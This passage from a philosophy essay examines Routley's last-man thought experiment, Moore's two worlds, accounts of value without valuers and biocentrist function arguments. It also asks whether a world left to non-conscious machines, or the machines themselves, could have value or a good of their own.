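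The effect of distance is harder to explain away. A forest forty light years from Earth should have as much intrinsic value as one in Finland. If we care less about it, perhaps we were responding to our own ties to the forests we know. Gratitude would explain this well, since a forest on another planet has never benefited anyone. But distance also weakens people's concern for other people. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that it should not, and hardly anyone concludes that distant strangers do not matter. This comparison gives only limited support to the view that forests have intrinsic value, because we have many other reasons to believe that strangers matter, whereas the case for unobserved forests relies heavily on the judgement itself.

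Kaarlaakso raises two further doubts about these variations. In some of them the man must act to save nature, while in Routley's story he only has to leave it alone, and philosophers disagree about how much that difference matters. The objection also depends on readers reacting as Peterson and Sandin expect, and a few philosophers cannot establish that by consulting their own reactions.

If distance weakens concern, it should also affect judgements about the machine world, which is in the future, may spread over other planets and contains nothing that anyone has grown up with. Indifference to its destruction would then be weak evidence that it has no value, just as indifference to the distant forest's destruction would be weak evidence that the forest has none.

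### The person imagining the forest

Sentientists suspect another rival explanation, which is that the imagined forest contains a hidden observer. *The Last Man – 2* accepts something close to this but does not treat it as a mistake. It argues that the empty world contains no perspective from which the last redwood has value, but that a living person who is asked whether the tree would have value answers from her own present perspective.

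Its example is a parent who buys life insurance so that the children will be secure after the parent's death. An insurance agent who replied that dead people do not care about anything would have misunderstood, because the parent cares now about what happens then. Similarly, a dying painter can think that her brushes will lose their value when nobody is left to use them, but that her paintings will still be beautiful.

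The insurance example shows that people can sensibly value a future that they will not be in. But the children in that example will be alive to enjoy their security, whereas nobody will be left to enjoy the redwood. The paintings are a closer match, but a sentientist will say that they will be beautiful to no one. So the examples show that we can legitimately judge the empty world now, but not what our judgement should be. That depends partly on whether there can be value without valuers.

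A cruder worry is that the imagined view is pleasant and the pleasure affects our answer. We can test this by choosing living things that nobody would want to look at. Imagine a planet whose only life is a grey film of bacteria on the floor of a sunless ocean. If someone still thinks it would be a pity to sterilise the planet, their judgement doesn't depend on a pleasant view.

Far fewer people are likely to think it wrong for the last man to destroy a film of bacteria than to destroy a forest. This could mean that their judgement about the forest depends mostly on its pleasant scenery. It could equally mean that they value diversity and complex organisation, and a film of bacteria has less of both. The test can show that some people's judgement does not depend on pleasant scenery, but it cannot show that everyone else's does.

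### Beauty and morality

People may be right that the forest has value and wrong only about what kind. Lynch and Wells (1998), in *Non-Anthropocentrism?*, argued that environmental philosophers have mistaken aesthetic value for moral value. They imagined someone on a jungle trail who sees a large animal attacking a human and shoots the animal. Almost everyone thinks this is right, even if they regret the death of a magnificent animal. Lynch and Wells thought that anyone who gives all living things equal worth should hesitate, and might even shoot the human because there are plenty of humans and few large predators. They called someone who reasons this way an "ecopath".

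In their view, both kinds of value call for reverence. Moral value creates immediate duties of care. Aesthetic value calls for quiet attention and restraint, because we want to protect the thing and we limit what we do to it for moral or practical purposes. They gave the example of a new national park that keeps out people who used to drive there. The drivers may be justly annoyed, and the beauty of the place can outweigh their annoyance, but it could never outweigh a human life.

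The jungle case is a good argument against strict equality between species, but it has little force against weaker views. A biocentrist who thinks that an animal counts for something, and a human for much more, will shoot without hesitation. The argument also doesn't apply to the last man, who has nobody to rescue. Lynch and Wells give a reason to rank the claims of people above those of forests, but they do not show that forests have no moral claims when people are absent.

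Their positive suggestion is more helpful because it fits a judgement people make about art. In 1974 Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's who defended a human-centred ethic, imagined that everyone was doomed to die the following Christmas Day. He thought anyone who cared about art would regret this even more if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition, but those who do need not think that anyone owes anything to a painting. Lamb notes that the philosopher H. J. McCloskey had written in 1965 that even the last person in the universe could have a duty to preserve a great painting without owing that duty *to* the painting.

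Hill's explanation can locate the fault in the last man, whereas the explanation from beauty, which likens his offence to burning a gallery, appeals to a feature of what he destroys. Someone who accepts the explanation from beauty can still say that the asteroid makes the world worse, provided that things can be beautiful with nobody to see them. But it gives them no reason to value living things as such. A lifeless canyon might be worth more than a field of nettles, and a world left to machines could have value too if they made anything beautiful.

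### Moore's two worlds

G. E. Moore considered the value of unseen beauty without imagining a destroyer, seventy years before Routley introduced one. Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the previous generation, had written in *The Methods of Ethics* that nobody would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that he did think it rational.

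Moore asked his readers to imagine a world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, trees, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion. Then he asked them to imagine the ugliest world possible, "simply one heap of filth" with no redeeming feature. No human being has ever lived in or seen either world, or ever can. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist than the ugly one, and that people would do well to produce it if they could.

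This applied what Moore called the method of isolation. To find out whether something has intrinsic value, we imagine it existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. To compare the intrinsic value of two things, we imagine each alone and ask which is better. Lamb points out that Routley's story works in much the same way. The last man's death leaves either a living Earth or a dead one, and because nobody will ever use either, any difference in value between them must be intrinsic.

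Moore's comparison is better suited than Routley's to the question about AI, because neither world contains anyone to blame. But it leaves several things undecided:

- Moore excluded human beings and not animals, so someone could put nightingales in the beautiful world and value it for their sake. A sentientist will insist on taking them out.
- One thing can be better than another without being good. Perhaps the filth has negative value and the beautiful world has none. To show that the beautiful world is good, we would have to compare it with nothing at all.
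- Moore told his readers to fill the ugly world with whatever disgusts them. Disgust is a human reaction, so the hidden observer may have returned.
- The comparison tests beauty and not life. Real filth is full of bacteria, and much of what makes the other world beautiful, such as its mountains and stars, is not alive.

To separate beauty from life, we could compare a lifeless planet of coloured crystal canyons with the planet that has the grey film of bacteria. Someone who would save the crystal planet agrees with Moore's 1903 view. Biocentrists should save the bacteria, since only the bacteria have a good of their own. Many people may find they have no settled view, although they were confident about the forest, which is both beautiful and alive.

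Moore only weakly supported the view that unseen nature matters. Later in *Principia Ethica* he wrote that the value of beauty's mere existence is "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of it. So even when he thought the unseen world had value, he would presumably have given it up for a modest amount of appreciation. The Routleys quoted this remark in 1980 and called his account chauvinistic. They argued against him with the example of beautiful worlds without conscious beings, although, as Lamb observes, he had used such worlds himself.

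Moore then abandoned the view altogether and ended up agreeing with Sidgwick. In *Ethics* (1912) he wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that an intrinsic good may always have to contain some pleasure. Thirty years later, in a reply to his critics, he held that no state of affairs can be good unless it involves somebody having an experience.

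Moore's change of mind doesn't show that his first answer was wrong, but it is awkward for his method, which relies only on careful reflection. He reflected on the question more carefully than most people ever will, and he came to opposite answers. Hill similarly wrote that "intuition is a poor arbiter" when an issue is this controversial, and he predicted that nature lovers and people inclined to destroy nature would judge the isolated forest differently.

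### Asking other people

The 2016 paper *Richard Routley* reported no known studies of how ordinary people react to the last man. In 2020, three researchers in Singapore ran one, described in *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings* (Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco, 2022). They surveyed 1,508 people, chosen to match the country's adult population in age, gender, race, income and region.

Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from one to seven. Some statements concerned intrinsic value, which the researchers defined as value a thing has independently of its relations to anything else. Others concerned relational value, which comes from a special relationship with people, such as love for a particular place. Both kinds of statement covered sentient beings, non-sentient beings and ecosystems, which gave six possible predictors of whether someone thinks humans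 have a duty to conserve nature for the future.

Participants then read a story in which a world war leaves one human alive. Shortly before dying, this person starts a device that destroys every living thing on Earth 1,000 months (about 83 years) later. In one version, people before the war had depended on nature as they do today, while in the other they no longer needed it. The best predictor of a sense of duty towards nature was the belief that sentient beings have intrinsic value. The researchers had expected this belief and the relational value of ecosystems to be the two most important predictors.

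The result gives some support to the suspicion that people object to the destruction in Routley's story largely because animals die. It does not show that people care nothing for plants, because it concerns only which belief best predicts a sense of duty, not whether the other beliefs matter. The device also kills animals and plants together, so a participant who cares only about deer has as much reason to object as one who cares about moss. And since somebody sets it off deliberately, an objection to the story doesn't show whether participants are judging the world left behind or the person who destroyed it.

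Among other psychologists, Joshua Rottman has studied moral concern for nature. Ali Ladak and colleagues have studied concern for AI with conjoint experiments, in which participants compare imaginary systems that differ in several features at once. Researchers can use these experiments to learn which features make people care about a machine. But someone who would protect an AI system because it seems kind may have no opinion about a planet where only machines remain and there is nobody for them to be kind to.

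There appears to be no experiment that isolates judgements about non-sentient nature with no one to observe it. A good one would vary one detail at a time: whether the destroyer is an asteroid or a man with a flamethrower, whether the planet has animals or only plants, and whether it is Earth or a planet nobody has heard of. Another version could replace the plants with machines that feel nothing.

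Even a perfect experiment would not satisfy Mannison, who wanted to know which answer is right, not which is common. He asked whether we should call those who don't share Routley's intuition "morally immature", and what moral maturity could mean here except coming to see things our way. Lynch and Wells, defending their own appeal to what everyone would think about the jungle case, said that such appeals are meant to remind people of what they already know from experience, not to predict the result of a poll. This is a fair defence for a case about rescuing someone from an animal, since most people know what it is to see another person in danger, but nobody has experienced a world without consciousness.

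Mannison was right that counting how many people agree could not establish that forests have value, but a survey could help explain why people judge as they do. Hill's explanation, the hidden-observer explanation, and Peterson and Sandin's claim that distance weakens the judgement are all partly claims about psychology. If people stopped making the judgement whenever an asteroid, rather than the man, destroyed the forest, those who condemn him would have much less reason to think they were responding to the forest's value.

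Pho and Thompson (2023), in *Saving the Last Person from Radical Scepticism*, try to avoid relying on surveys or intuitions. They respond to Toby Svoboda, who argued that people can never justifiably attribute intrinsic value to nature because they can never have evidence of it. They reply that his argument leaves us at worst uncertain whether nature has intrinsic value. They add that there is reason to believe that at least some natural things would have it if anything does, and they think the two points together can justify attributing it to nature. Uncertainty alone would be as good a reason to attribute intrinsic value to gravel, so extending the argument to machines that feel nothing would require a reason to think they are more likely than gravel to have it.

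## Can anything have value when no one is left to value it?

### Valued by someone, or good for someone

When Sigal Samuel told the successionists that value is always value to someone, she could have meant that nothing has value unless someone values it, or that nothing has value unless it does someone some good. The first claim is about the source of value, and the second is about which things can have it. A father who loves his daughter for her own sake values her without thinking of what she does for him. Even if her worth came entirely from other people's love, which is hard to believe, it would still belong to her.

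A forest could likewise be valuable for its own sake even if people make it so by valuing it. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, takes up the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's argument that the usual contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value conflates two distinctions, one between ends and means and another between things whose value is their own and things that get it from elsewhere. A forest that people value for its own sake would be an end that gets its value from elsewhere.

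Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, replies to researchers who thought that conservation planning needed only instrumental value. They had called art instrumentally valuable because its value depends on how people respond to it. Hyde answers that values can be anthropogenic (come from humans) without being anthropocentric (concerned only with human advantage). The Routleys' campaigner, who makes sacrifices for a wilderness she never expects to visit, is an example of someone with such values.

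Sentientists could easily make the same mistake when defending the premise that a world has intrinsic value only if something in it is good for some being. Their argument that a world without consciousness is worthless needs this premise, but the premise does not follow from the claim that there is no value without valuers. That claim is about the source of value, and it leaves open whether a valuer can value something that benefits nobody.

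### Does the valuer have to be there at the time?

Don Mannison, who was not convinced that the last man does wrong, also took the strictest view on this question. According to Lamb, he held that without valuers there are no values. On this view, once the last man is dead, a wrecked Earth is no worse than a living one. Lamb points out that a kinder last man, who spent his final hours protecting the forest, would have achieved nothing better. Mannison could accept both results, but most people who find Routley's story compelling will not.

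Robert Elliot proposed a less demanding view in the 1978 talk that became *Why Preserve Species?* (1980). He agreed that value exists only if there are individuals who value things. But in a passage that Lamb quotes, he said that "it does not matter whether that individual predates or postdates" the thing valued. People alive now value giant sequoias for their own sake, so sequoias still standing a thousand years after the last human would have intrinsic value. The last man's contempt for them would not change this, because other people valued them before him. Elliot noted that his account gives Routley's argument some support, and the account does not require value to exist apart from minds.

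One might object that a forest planet could exist that nobody ever hears of. Elliot can reply that people value kinds of things, and that anyone who values wild forests wherever they may be already values that one. In a 1997 book he went further. He thought that if evolution had produced complex life but never a conscious organism, the world would still have had value, because he, in this world, values such a world. But his account cannot give value to anything that nobody actually values at any time, so if people had all been indifferent to plants, the last man would have destroyed nothing of value.

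J. Baird Callicott also makes people the source of value but not its only bearers. In *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995), he tells the story of Edwin Pister, a California biologist who fought all the way to the US Supreme Court to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized fish in a desert pool. Colleagues kept asking Pister what good the fish was. He eventually found that it worked to reply, "What good are you?" Most people hope to be useful but don't think they would lose their claim to life if they weren't.

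Callicott concludes that intrinsic value exists but is not built into people or fish as mass is built into a billiard ball. He treats "value" as primarily a verb. Subjects value things as they desire things, and without valuing subjects nothing would be valuable. The valuing need not be arbitrary. Abolitionists gave slaveholders reasons to value enslaved people for their own sake, and environmentalists can give reasons to value a species. Callicott does not say whether a thing has value only while someone values it. If it does, the forest loses its value when the last human dies, as Mannison thought. Otherwise, Callicott can agree with Elliot.

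Projectivism, which is closely related to these views, holds that people project their feelings onto things and then seem to find value there. David Hume wrote that taste gilds or stains natural objects with colours borrowed from sentiment. Alan Carter applied this view to Routley's case in a 2004 paper, "Projectivism and the Last Person Argument". In earlier work, he had observed that many people condemn both cruelty to individual animals and the extinction of species, although theories that explain the first judgment often don't address the second. Projectivism can explain both, because people can have feelings about a species as well as about an individual animal.

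A projectivist can answer the last-person argument even though a dead world contains nobody to do the projecting. The people who judge the story are alive, and they can project their feelings onto a world they will never see, much as Elliot's valuers do. Routley, writing as Sylvan in 1986, objected instead that if beauty is only in us, developers who destroy a beautiful place do something to the people who enjoyed it and nothing to the place. This seems too quick, because a projectivist who cares about the place itself will be angry about what was done to it, whatever the source of the anger.

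### The Routleys' possible valuer

In 1980 the Routleys rejected both objectivism and subjectivism about value. Objectivists think that a forest has value whether or not anyone values it, just as it has mass whether or not anyone weighs it. The Routleys objected that we would then need a special moral sense to detect value. Hyde compares this to the puzzle of how anyone could know about numbers if they exist independently of us. Subjectivists avoid this puzzle, but they make value depend on valuers who actually exist, which the Routleys thought gave the wrong answer about worlds without valuers.

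The Routleys called their alternative "nonjective". It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. On their view, whatever has value in one world depends on a valuer in *some* world, but not necessarily the same one. Their example was a world with a rich variety of plants and no valuers. They thought this world was fine, and that it could be fine because a valuer in another world ranks it that way. The valuer does not have to be actual. Something could therefore have intrinsic value even if nobody has ever valued it or ever will, which Elliot's account does not allow.

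If anything that some possible person would value were valuable, everything would be valuable, since some possible person would admire even a wrecked valley. The Routleys' example of such a person was a spokesman for the local development association. They replied that the valuer cannot be just anyone, because which valuer counts depends on the values concerned.

Hyde uses colour to illustrate how value might depend on valuers without any being present. A tomato in a locked cellar is still red, because it would look red to a normal observer in normal light. Sylvan eventually rejected this comparison. Lamb suggests this is because, on the standard account of colour, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to suitable observers. Sylvan accepted that if a forest is valuable, some possible valuer appreciates it, but he denied that a possible valuer's approval guarantees that a thing is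 valuable.

This protects the theory from the development association, but if the value of the forest determines which valuer counts, then the valuer cannot explain why the forest is valuable. The account starts to look like objectivism, with a valuer who only recognises value that is already there. Mathews reports that critics soon found it strained. It still differs from objectivism in one way, because it denies that a thing could have value that no possible mind could recognise.

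The Routleys also needed to explain how anyone finds out what is valuable. Adapting an idea from the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, Sylvan later answered that we learn about value mainly through feeling, as we learn about colour through sight. He accepted that feelings can mislead us, since someone may be terrified by harmless spiders and unmoved by the slaughter of dolphins. A theory of value therefore has to separate reliable feelings from unreliable ones, and he thought its claims are true only relative to some framework, such as a culture's. He insisted that some frameworks are better than others, but he had to judge this from within one.

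### The last possible person

The philosopher Zach Weber tested this account in *The Modal Last Man* (2011). He pointed out that Routley's story was meant to separate the trees from people altogether, and he thought that bringing in possible people conceded that the trees have no value of their own. He therefore imagined a last man who is the only *possible* person, with every other possible world empty. Weber thought that if the original last man does wrong by cutting down all the trees, so does this one, even though there is no other possible person to give the trees value.

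Lamb replied in the comments that he took the Routleys to require only that someone could recognise a thing's value and support it with a theory. In his view, anyone who insists that the trees would be valuable even if no one could do this is simply declaring themselves an objectivist. Lamb agreed that the modal last man does wrong, but added that he himself could judge this only because he was an actual man considering the case. Weber accepted the label "blunt objectivism" and conceded that someone is always doing the imagining.

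The exchange contains both halves of a dilemma that Weber set out in 2016. If the last man is close enough to ordinary human concerns that his act still offends against somebody's values, our judgement might reflect those values and is not evidence about the forest's intrinsic value. If the story removes every trace of human valuing, it becomes unclear what "valuable" or "wrong" could mean in it. The experiment works only if the man is far enough from human valuing to avoid the first problem and near enough to avoid the second, and no version of the story seems to meet both conditions.

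Weber's solution was an "ultramodal" last man, the only person in any world, possible or impossible. An impossible world is one where incompatible claims are true together, such as a statement and its denial. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so such worlds would be useless for reasoning. Routley had helped to develop logics in which this does not happen. Weber thinks we can use one of these to reason sensibly about a case that meets both conditions, even though no consistent case can meet them.

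This argument is ingenious, and it uses Routley's own logic to defend his ethics. But few people who condemn the last man are thinking about impossible worlds, and it is hard to say what intuition anyone has about a case that cannot be described consistently. A sceptic may conclude instead that the experiment cannot do what Weber wants. The dilemma is also less serious for Elliot and Callicott, who never claimed that there could be value without any valuing. They need only the weaker claim that people can value a forest for its own sake.

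### Loving or loathing the machine world

None of these philosophers discussed a world run by machines, so what follows extends their accounts to that case.

On Elliot's account, the last humans could give the machine world intrinsic value by valuing it for its own sake before they died, even though nobody would be left to value it afterwards. If people had only ever loathed the idea, or had wanted the machines only as a monument to themselves, that world would have no intrinsic value, however brilliant the machines were. The forest world's value depends on human attitudes in the same way. The two worlds differ in value only because many people care about forests for their own sake, while few care that way about machines that feel nothing.

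People will probably disagree about the machines. Lamb considers what a subjectivist should say when one person values a thing for its own sake and another assigns it negative value. The two attitudes do not cancel out. Either the thing is both valuable and vile, which is hard to make sense of, or it is valuable for one person and vile for the other. On the second option, an enthusiast and a critic of AI succession could both be right about the machine world.

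This does not help the last human decide whether the machines are worth leaving on. Knowing that they are if she or somebody else values them does not give her a reason to value them. She needs reasons of the kind that Callicott thinks environmentalists can give for valuing species. If her reasons for valuing a forest also apply to the machines, she should either value both or look for a difference between them.

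Some possible valuer would surely admire the machine world, but on the Routleys' account only appropriate valuers count, and identifying them requires a theory of what is valuable. Their own theory gave weight to diversity, stability, integrity, harmony and naturalness, and a machine world might score well on several of these. Sylvan's view of feelings also suggests some caution, because a person's coldness towards a planet of servers could be a correct response or a mistaken one, like the fear of harmless spiders.

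Objectivists hold that value is mind-independent, which Elliot, in a later paper, explained as not depending on any valuer's approval, even hypothetically. If the machine world had value of this kind, it would keep it even if everyone who had ever lived found that world repulsive. But an objectivist need not think that the machine world has any value. G. E. Moore, an objectivist, came to believe that nothing is good unless it involves somebody's experience. Elliot also distinguished the claim that value is mind-independent from the claim that anyone acquainted with an objective value is bound to be moved by it. An objectivist who accepts only the first claim has no guarantee that machines clever enough to recognise value would care about it.

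### Could the machines be the valuers?

Although Mannison's principle seems to rule out value in any world without people, the machine world may still contain valuers. It could have systems that rank outcomes, protect some things and give up others. If those systems count as valuers, the machine world could contain value even on the strictest account.

Callicott's theory excludes non-conscious machines as valuers, because he defines valuing as the act of a conscious subject. Yet he thinks Rolston argued persuasively that a valuer need not be conscious. Rolston holds that plants defend their lives without having experiences, and Callicott accepts that these defences are valuable to the plants. If an oak can be a valuer, a lack of consciousness does not by itself disqualify a machine. But this view makes valuing so common that Mannison's principle would hardly ever apply, since even a planet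 with only moss would have many valuers.

According to Mathews, the Routleys conceded that valuing takes some form of mind or consciousness, and so denied that a forest could confer value on itself. That leaves it unclear whether an unconscious mind could value anything. In 1979, Routley and Routley pointed out that some valuers may not be human. They also said that a valuer can prefer what has less value, as a smoker may prefer another cigarette to a walk while ranking the walk higher. So even if a machine can want things without feeling anything, it may not value them.

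Suppose two machines each look after a grove of redwoods. One does so because its program adds a point for every living tree. The other has compared the grove with other uses of the land, can explain its decision to keep the trees, and would change its mind if it discovered that they were plastic. The second machine comes much closer to valuing the redwoods. A sentientist will say it only behaves as if it valued them. Sylvan held that we come to know values through feeling and desire, so he might have thought the machine lacked the usual evidence. But a machine could learn a great deal about value from what people have written, just as a colour-blind person can learn from others which tomatoes are red.

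The simplest form of subjectivism holds that a thing has value whenever some valuer values it. If machines count as valuers, this view has the unwelcome result that if a system valued polished steel balls for their own sake and covered a continent with them, the balls would have intrinsic value. Human eccentrics raise the same problem on a smaller scale, so it is not specific to machines. It does suggest that a subjectivist should require more than valuing alone, perhaps that the valuer is well informed and can give reasons. This condition would rule out some humans and could conceivably be met by a machine.

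The ability to confer value also does not show that machines have value themselves. The machine that looks after the redwoods might be the source of the trees' value but have no intrinsic value unless it or someone else valued it for its own sake. Suppose the last human asks it Pister's question, what good it is. It might answer, as a person would, that it would still matter if it were no use to anybody. Callicott thinks people know this about themselves by introspection, as surely as they know they are conscious. No system in the machine world has any experience to introspect, so the machine could not know its own worth in that way, even if its answer were true.

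## If trees have a good of their own, do machines?

### The function argument

Biocentrists think an oak has a good of its own, even though it can't introspect, because of how it is organised. Its roots take in water, its leaves make sugar and its bark keeps out fungi, and together these keep the tree alive and let it reproduce. Rain is therefore good for the oak and drought is bad for it. A data centre also has parts that do different jobs and together keep it running, so perhaps things can be good or bad for it too.

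In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, the philosopher Parisa Moosavi reduces the biocentrists' reasoning to one premise and a conclusion: all living organisms are goal-directed, functionally organised systems, so they all have a good of their own. Functions connect the premise to the conclusion because they supply a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. For example, the function of a fungus's spores is to land on soil and grow into new fungi. Pouring acid on the fungus stops this, so it harms the fungus whether or not anybody likes fungi.

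Moosavi uses "interests" as another name for a good of one's own, so in her sense a thing can have interests without having a mind. Feinberg, who thought that interests are made of wants, used the word more narrowly. The argument does not establish moral status, since having a good of one's own may not be enough for that.

Goodpaster and Taylor relied on plants' evident tendency to grow, heal and reproduce. Since nobody designed wild plants, later biocentrists needed to explain what makes taking in water a root's purpose and not just something it does. Whether machines have a good of their own depends largely on that explanation.

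### What a heart is for

A healthy heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The selected-effect account, which Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others developed after Larry Wright's work of 1973, explains the difference by history. The function of a part is, roughly, the effect for which natural selection preserved it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, so pumping, unlike thumping, helps to explain why there are hearts today. The account also explains why a heart that can no longer pump is malfunctioning, since it still has the function of pumping because of its ancestry.

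John Basl, an American philosopher, used this idea to say what is good for a non-sentient organism. According to Dunnington's review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl's 2019 book, he first gave biocentrism the best foundation he could find and then argued that biocentrism is false anyway. Moosavi quotes his two definitions, which amount to this:

- Something is good for a non-sentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one of them.
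- An organism has something as an end if and only if there was selection for that thing, at the level of individual organisms, in the population from which it descends.

Weeds exist today because their ancestors survived and reproduced. On Basl's definitions, survival and reproduction are therefore among their ends, so weedkiller is bad for weeds even if it pleases the gardener. Feinberg had taken talk of weeds flourishing to be ironic or metaphorical, but on these definitions it is literally true. Basl also thought that his definitions avoid arbitrariness, because facts about the past determine a weed's ends. He thought they also explain why the weed itself benefits, since the ends are its own.

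The definitions assume that a being can have a welfare without being conscious. Dunnington explains that Basl considered two rival kinds of theory, in which welfare depends either on conscious states alone or on how they relate to the world. If either kind is right, biocentrism fails. Basl preferred theories on which some things are good for a being whatever it thinks or feels. Aristotle held something like this about friendship. A man whose friends secretly despise him is missing something even if he never finds out. A sentientist can agree about the man and still deny that trees have a welfare, because the man is conscious and friendship could matter to him.

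### Corkscrews and computers

A chef's knife has a curved blade that lets it rock on the board and an edge sharp enough for fine cuts. Cooks say that washing it by hand is good for it. If functional organisation is enough for a good of one's own, the knife and every computer seem to have one. Philosophers call this the problem of scope. Most have taken it as a reason to reject the function argument, since the cooks presumably mean that washing by hand keeps the knife working well for them.

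Basl turned the problem into a dilemma for biocentrists, who hold that whatever has a welfare has moral status. If they deny that plants and microbes have a welfare, they have no reason left to grant them moral status. If they say that selection gives plants and microbes a welfare, they must say the same of corkscrews and computers, because designers selected their parts too. By the biocentrists' own rule, corkscrews and computers would then have moral status, a conclusion Basl thinks no biocentrist will want to accept.

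Basl thinks that corkscrews and computers really have a welfare, but he denies that this welfare gives moral status to them, or to weeds, fungi and trees. He argues only that a welfare of this kind is not enough for moral status, and he isn't defending sentientism. The program that opens irrigation valves on a timetable, for fields that nobody will harvest, has no desires and no autonomy. On Basl's view, a stuck valve is still bad for the program, but nobody has a duty to unstick it for the program's sake.

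Ecocentrists can't easily use Basl's account either. In Dunnington's summary, Basl finds evidence that natural selection acts on some groups of organisms, but rarely on species and never on ecosystems. An ecosystem would then have no ends, and so no welfare. This matters only to ecocentrists who think a forest as a whole can be better or worse off. One can value a forest's diversity or integrity without thinking that.

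### Natural selection and borrowed purposes

In 1998 the philosopher Gary Varner tried to exclude machines by making natural selection a requirement for having interests. On his view, an organism has interests because natural selection gave its parts their functions, whereas a knife has no interests because its functions come from its designer's intentions.

Varner's line is clear, but Moosavi finds no explanation of why it should matter. Natural selection is a process in which some things leave more copies than others, and it's not obvious why this would give something a good of its own if deliberate design cannot. Dunnington reports a theological version of this point. If design could not give things ends, organisms that God designed for a purpose would have no ends, yet people have usually thought a designer makes purpose more evident.

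Varner's requirement also covers things that almost nobody thinks have interests. The philosopher Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection, because they replicate and some kinds spread more than others.

Synthetic organisms pose the opposite problem because they seem to have a good of their own but lack the right history. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a chemically synthesised genome into a bacterial cell, which then grew and divided. That genome was largely a copy of a natural one, but other researchers hope to build living cells from scratch. The philosopher Sune Holm imagined such a cell, called Arto, designed only to sustain itself and reproduce. Arto would die if its membrane stopped filtering what enters and leaves, as a yeast cell would. Varner has to say that this damage is bad for the yeast but not for Arto.

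Holm concluded that functions should not depend on history. Basl (2012), in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology*, replied that functions should depend on history, but that the history need not be natural. Arto's designers chose the membrane because it would act as a filter. On Basl's view, that choice is also a form of selection, so Arto has interests. Basl readily accepted that ordinary artefacts therefore have interests too.

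Basl also had to consider things with no history of selection. He imagined tossing some gears over his shoulder and having them land, by chance, as something identical to a clock. He thinks it isn't a clock, because it isn't there to tell the time, and leaving it unwound doesn't frustrate any purpose. He says the same about an organism that pops into existence by chance. This is plausible for the gears but much harder to believe about an oak. If an oak formed by chance were wilting beside an ordinary one, rain would revive both, but Basl's account implies that it would be good only for the ordinary one.

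Taylor instead held that a machine's goals are derivative, because they come from the people who made it, while a living thing's goals are its own. Basl and the philosopher Ronald Sandler identified two possible meanings of "derivative" and found that neither separates machines from organisms.

The claim that a machine's goals are not its own could mean that the machine exists only to serve somebody else's purposes. But farmers breed sheep for wool and meat, and breaking a sheep's legs is still bad for the sheep. The claim could also mean that we can't explain the machine's goals without mentioning somebody else's intentions. That is also true of a woman who became a violinist because her parents steered her towards music from the age of four, but a good concert is still a success for her. Basl and Sandler make both points with synthetic organisms, which people design for a use but which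 can thrive or sicken like any other living thing.

The sheep and the violinist show that a being can have a good of its own even if its goals came from others, but not that a corkscrew has one. The sheep and the violinist are both conscious, and a sentientist will say this is why we so readily agree that things can go badly for them. An engineered bacterium avoids that objection, but someone who doubts that things can be good or bad for wild bacteria will also doubt it for engineered ones.

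### Systems that keep themselves going

Holm's alternative was the organisational account of function, on which a part's function is whatever it currently contributes to maintaining the system that maintains it. A heart, for example, pumps blood to the body's cells, including its own, and so helps to maintain itself. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* connects this approach with Immanuel Kant's idea of a natural purpose, a being that is organised and also organises itself.

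This account gives much more natural answers about strange organisms than selection does. Arto's membrane has a function because it helps to keep Arto alive, and the chance-made oak benefits from rain exactly as its neighbour does. *Organism and Artifact?* defends the approach for what it calls "Paley organisms", living things produced by intelligent design rather than evolution. The account also excludes knives and corkscrews, since a knife does nothing to keep itself sharp.

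But a candle flame keeps itself going too. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and also draws in fresh air. Holm conceded, as Basl notes, that his account might have to grant interests to flames and hurricanes. Supporters of the organisational account have added conditions to exclude them. One is closure, which roughly means that the system's activity maintains the structures that make that activity possible. Another is differentiation, which requires distinct parts that make distinct contributions. A flame fails differentiation because it has no organs.

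Mossio and Bich (2017) put the requirement in terms of self-constraint. A constraint in this sense channels a process without being used up by it, as an artery channels blood. They argued that a causal circle is necessary but not sufficient for a system to have ends of its own, and that organisms have such ends because their constraints depend on one another. They called this mutual dependence closure and thought it was highly unlikely outside biology.

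The philosopher Justin Garson argued that even the stricter conditions are too easy to meet, using panic disorder as his example. One attack makes a person watch anxiously for bodily sensations, which makes another attack more likely. She also starts to avoid the place where the attack happened, so she never learns that her fears were mistaken. Each habit helps sustain the disorder in its own way, but doctors do not think that the habits have the function of preserving it, or that a cure would harm the disorder.

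The conditions for having a good of one's own could be refined further, but they cannot exclude all non-living things unless they mention life. Basl thought it would be arbitrary to say that self-maintenance matters only when a biological system does it. In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Holm (2017) later criticised Basl and Sandler for relying on selection and examined whether an organisational account could solve the problem of scope. Such an account can exclude kitchen utensils, but it might not exclude a machine that rebuilt itself.

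### Who benefits?

Moosavi thinks the selected-effect and organisational accounts share a deeper fault, in that both try to derive a good from purely causal facts. She uses Bedau's example of a stick that floats down a river, catches on a rock and creates a backwash that pins it in place. The backwash explains why the stick is still there, but the stick is not there in order to make a backwash, and staying put does it no good. To infer that an effect is good for something because it keeps that thing in existence, we would also have to assume that its continued existence is a good thing.

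She adds that Basl's account overlooks the question of who benefits from an end. An exercise routine's purpose is to make someone fitter, but the routine gains nothing when that person gets fit. A heart's end is to circulate blood, but the animal benefits, and it would be odd to say that the heart has a separate welfare.

Moosavi therefore starts from what she calls a non-reductionist account, which Bedau and Peter McLaughlin have defended. On this account, calling something a function already assumes that it does some good for somebody or something. Nobody says that a heart has the function of thumping, because thumping does the animal no good. Her version of the argument runs as follows:

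1. Living organisms are goal-directed, functionally organised systems.
2. Where there are functions, there is a beneficiary with a good of its own.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the ends or interests of anyone outside it.
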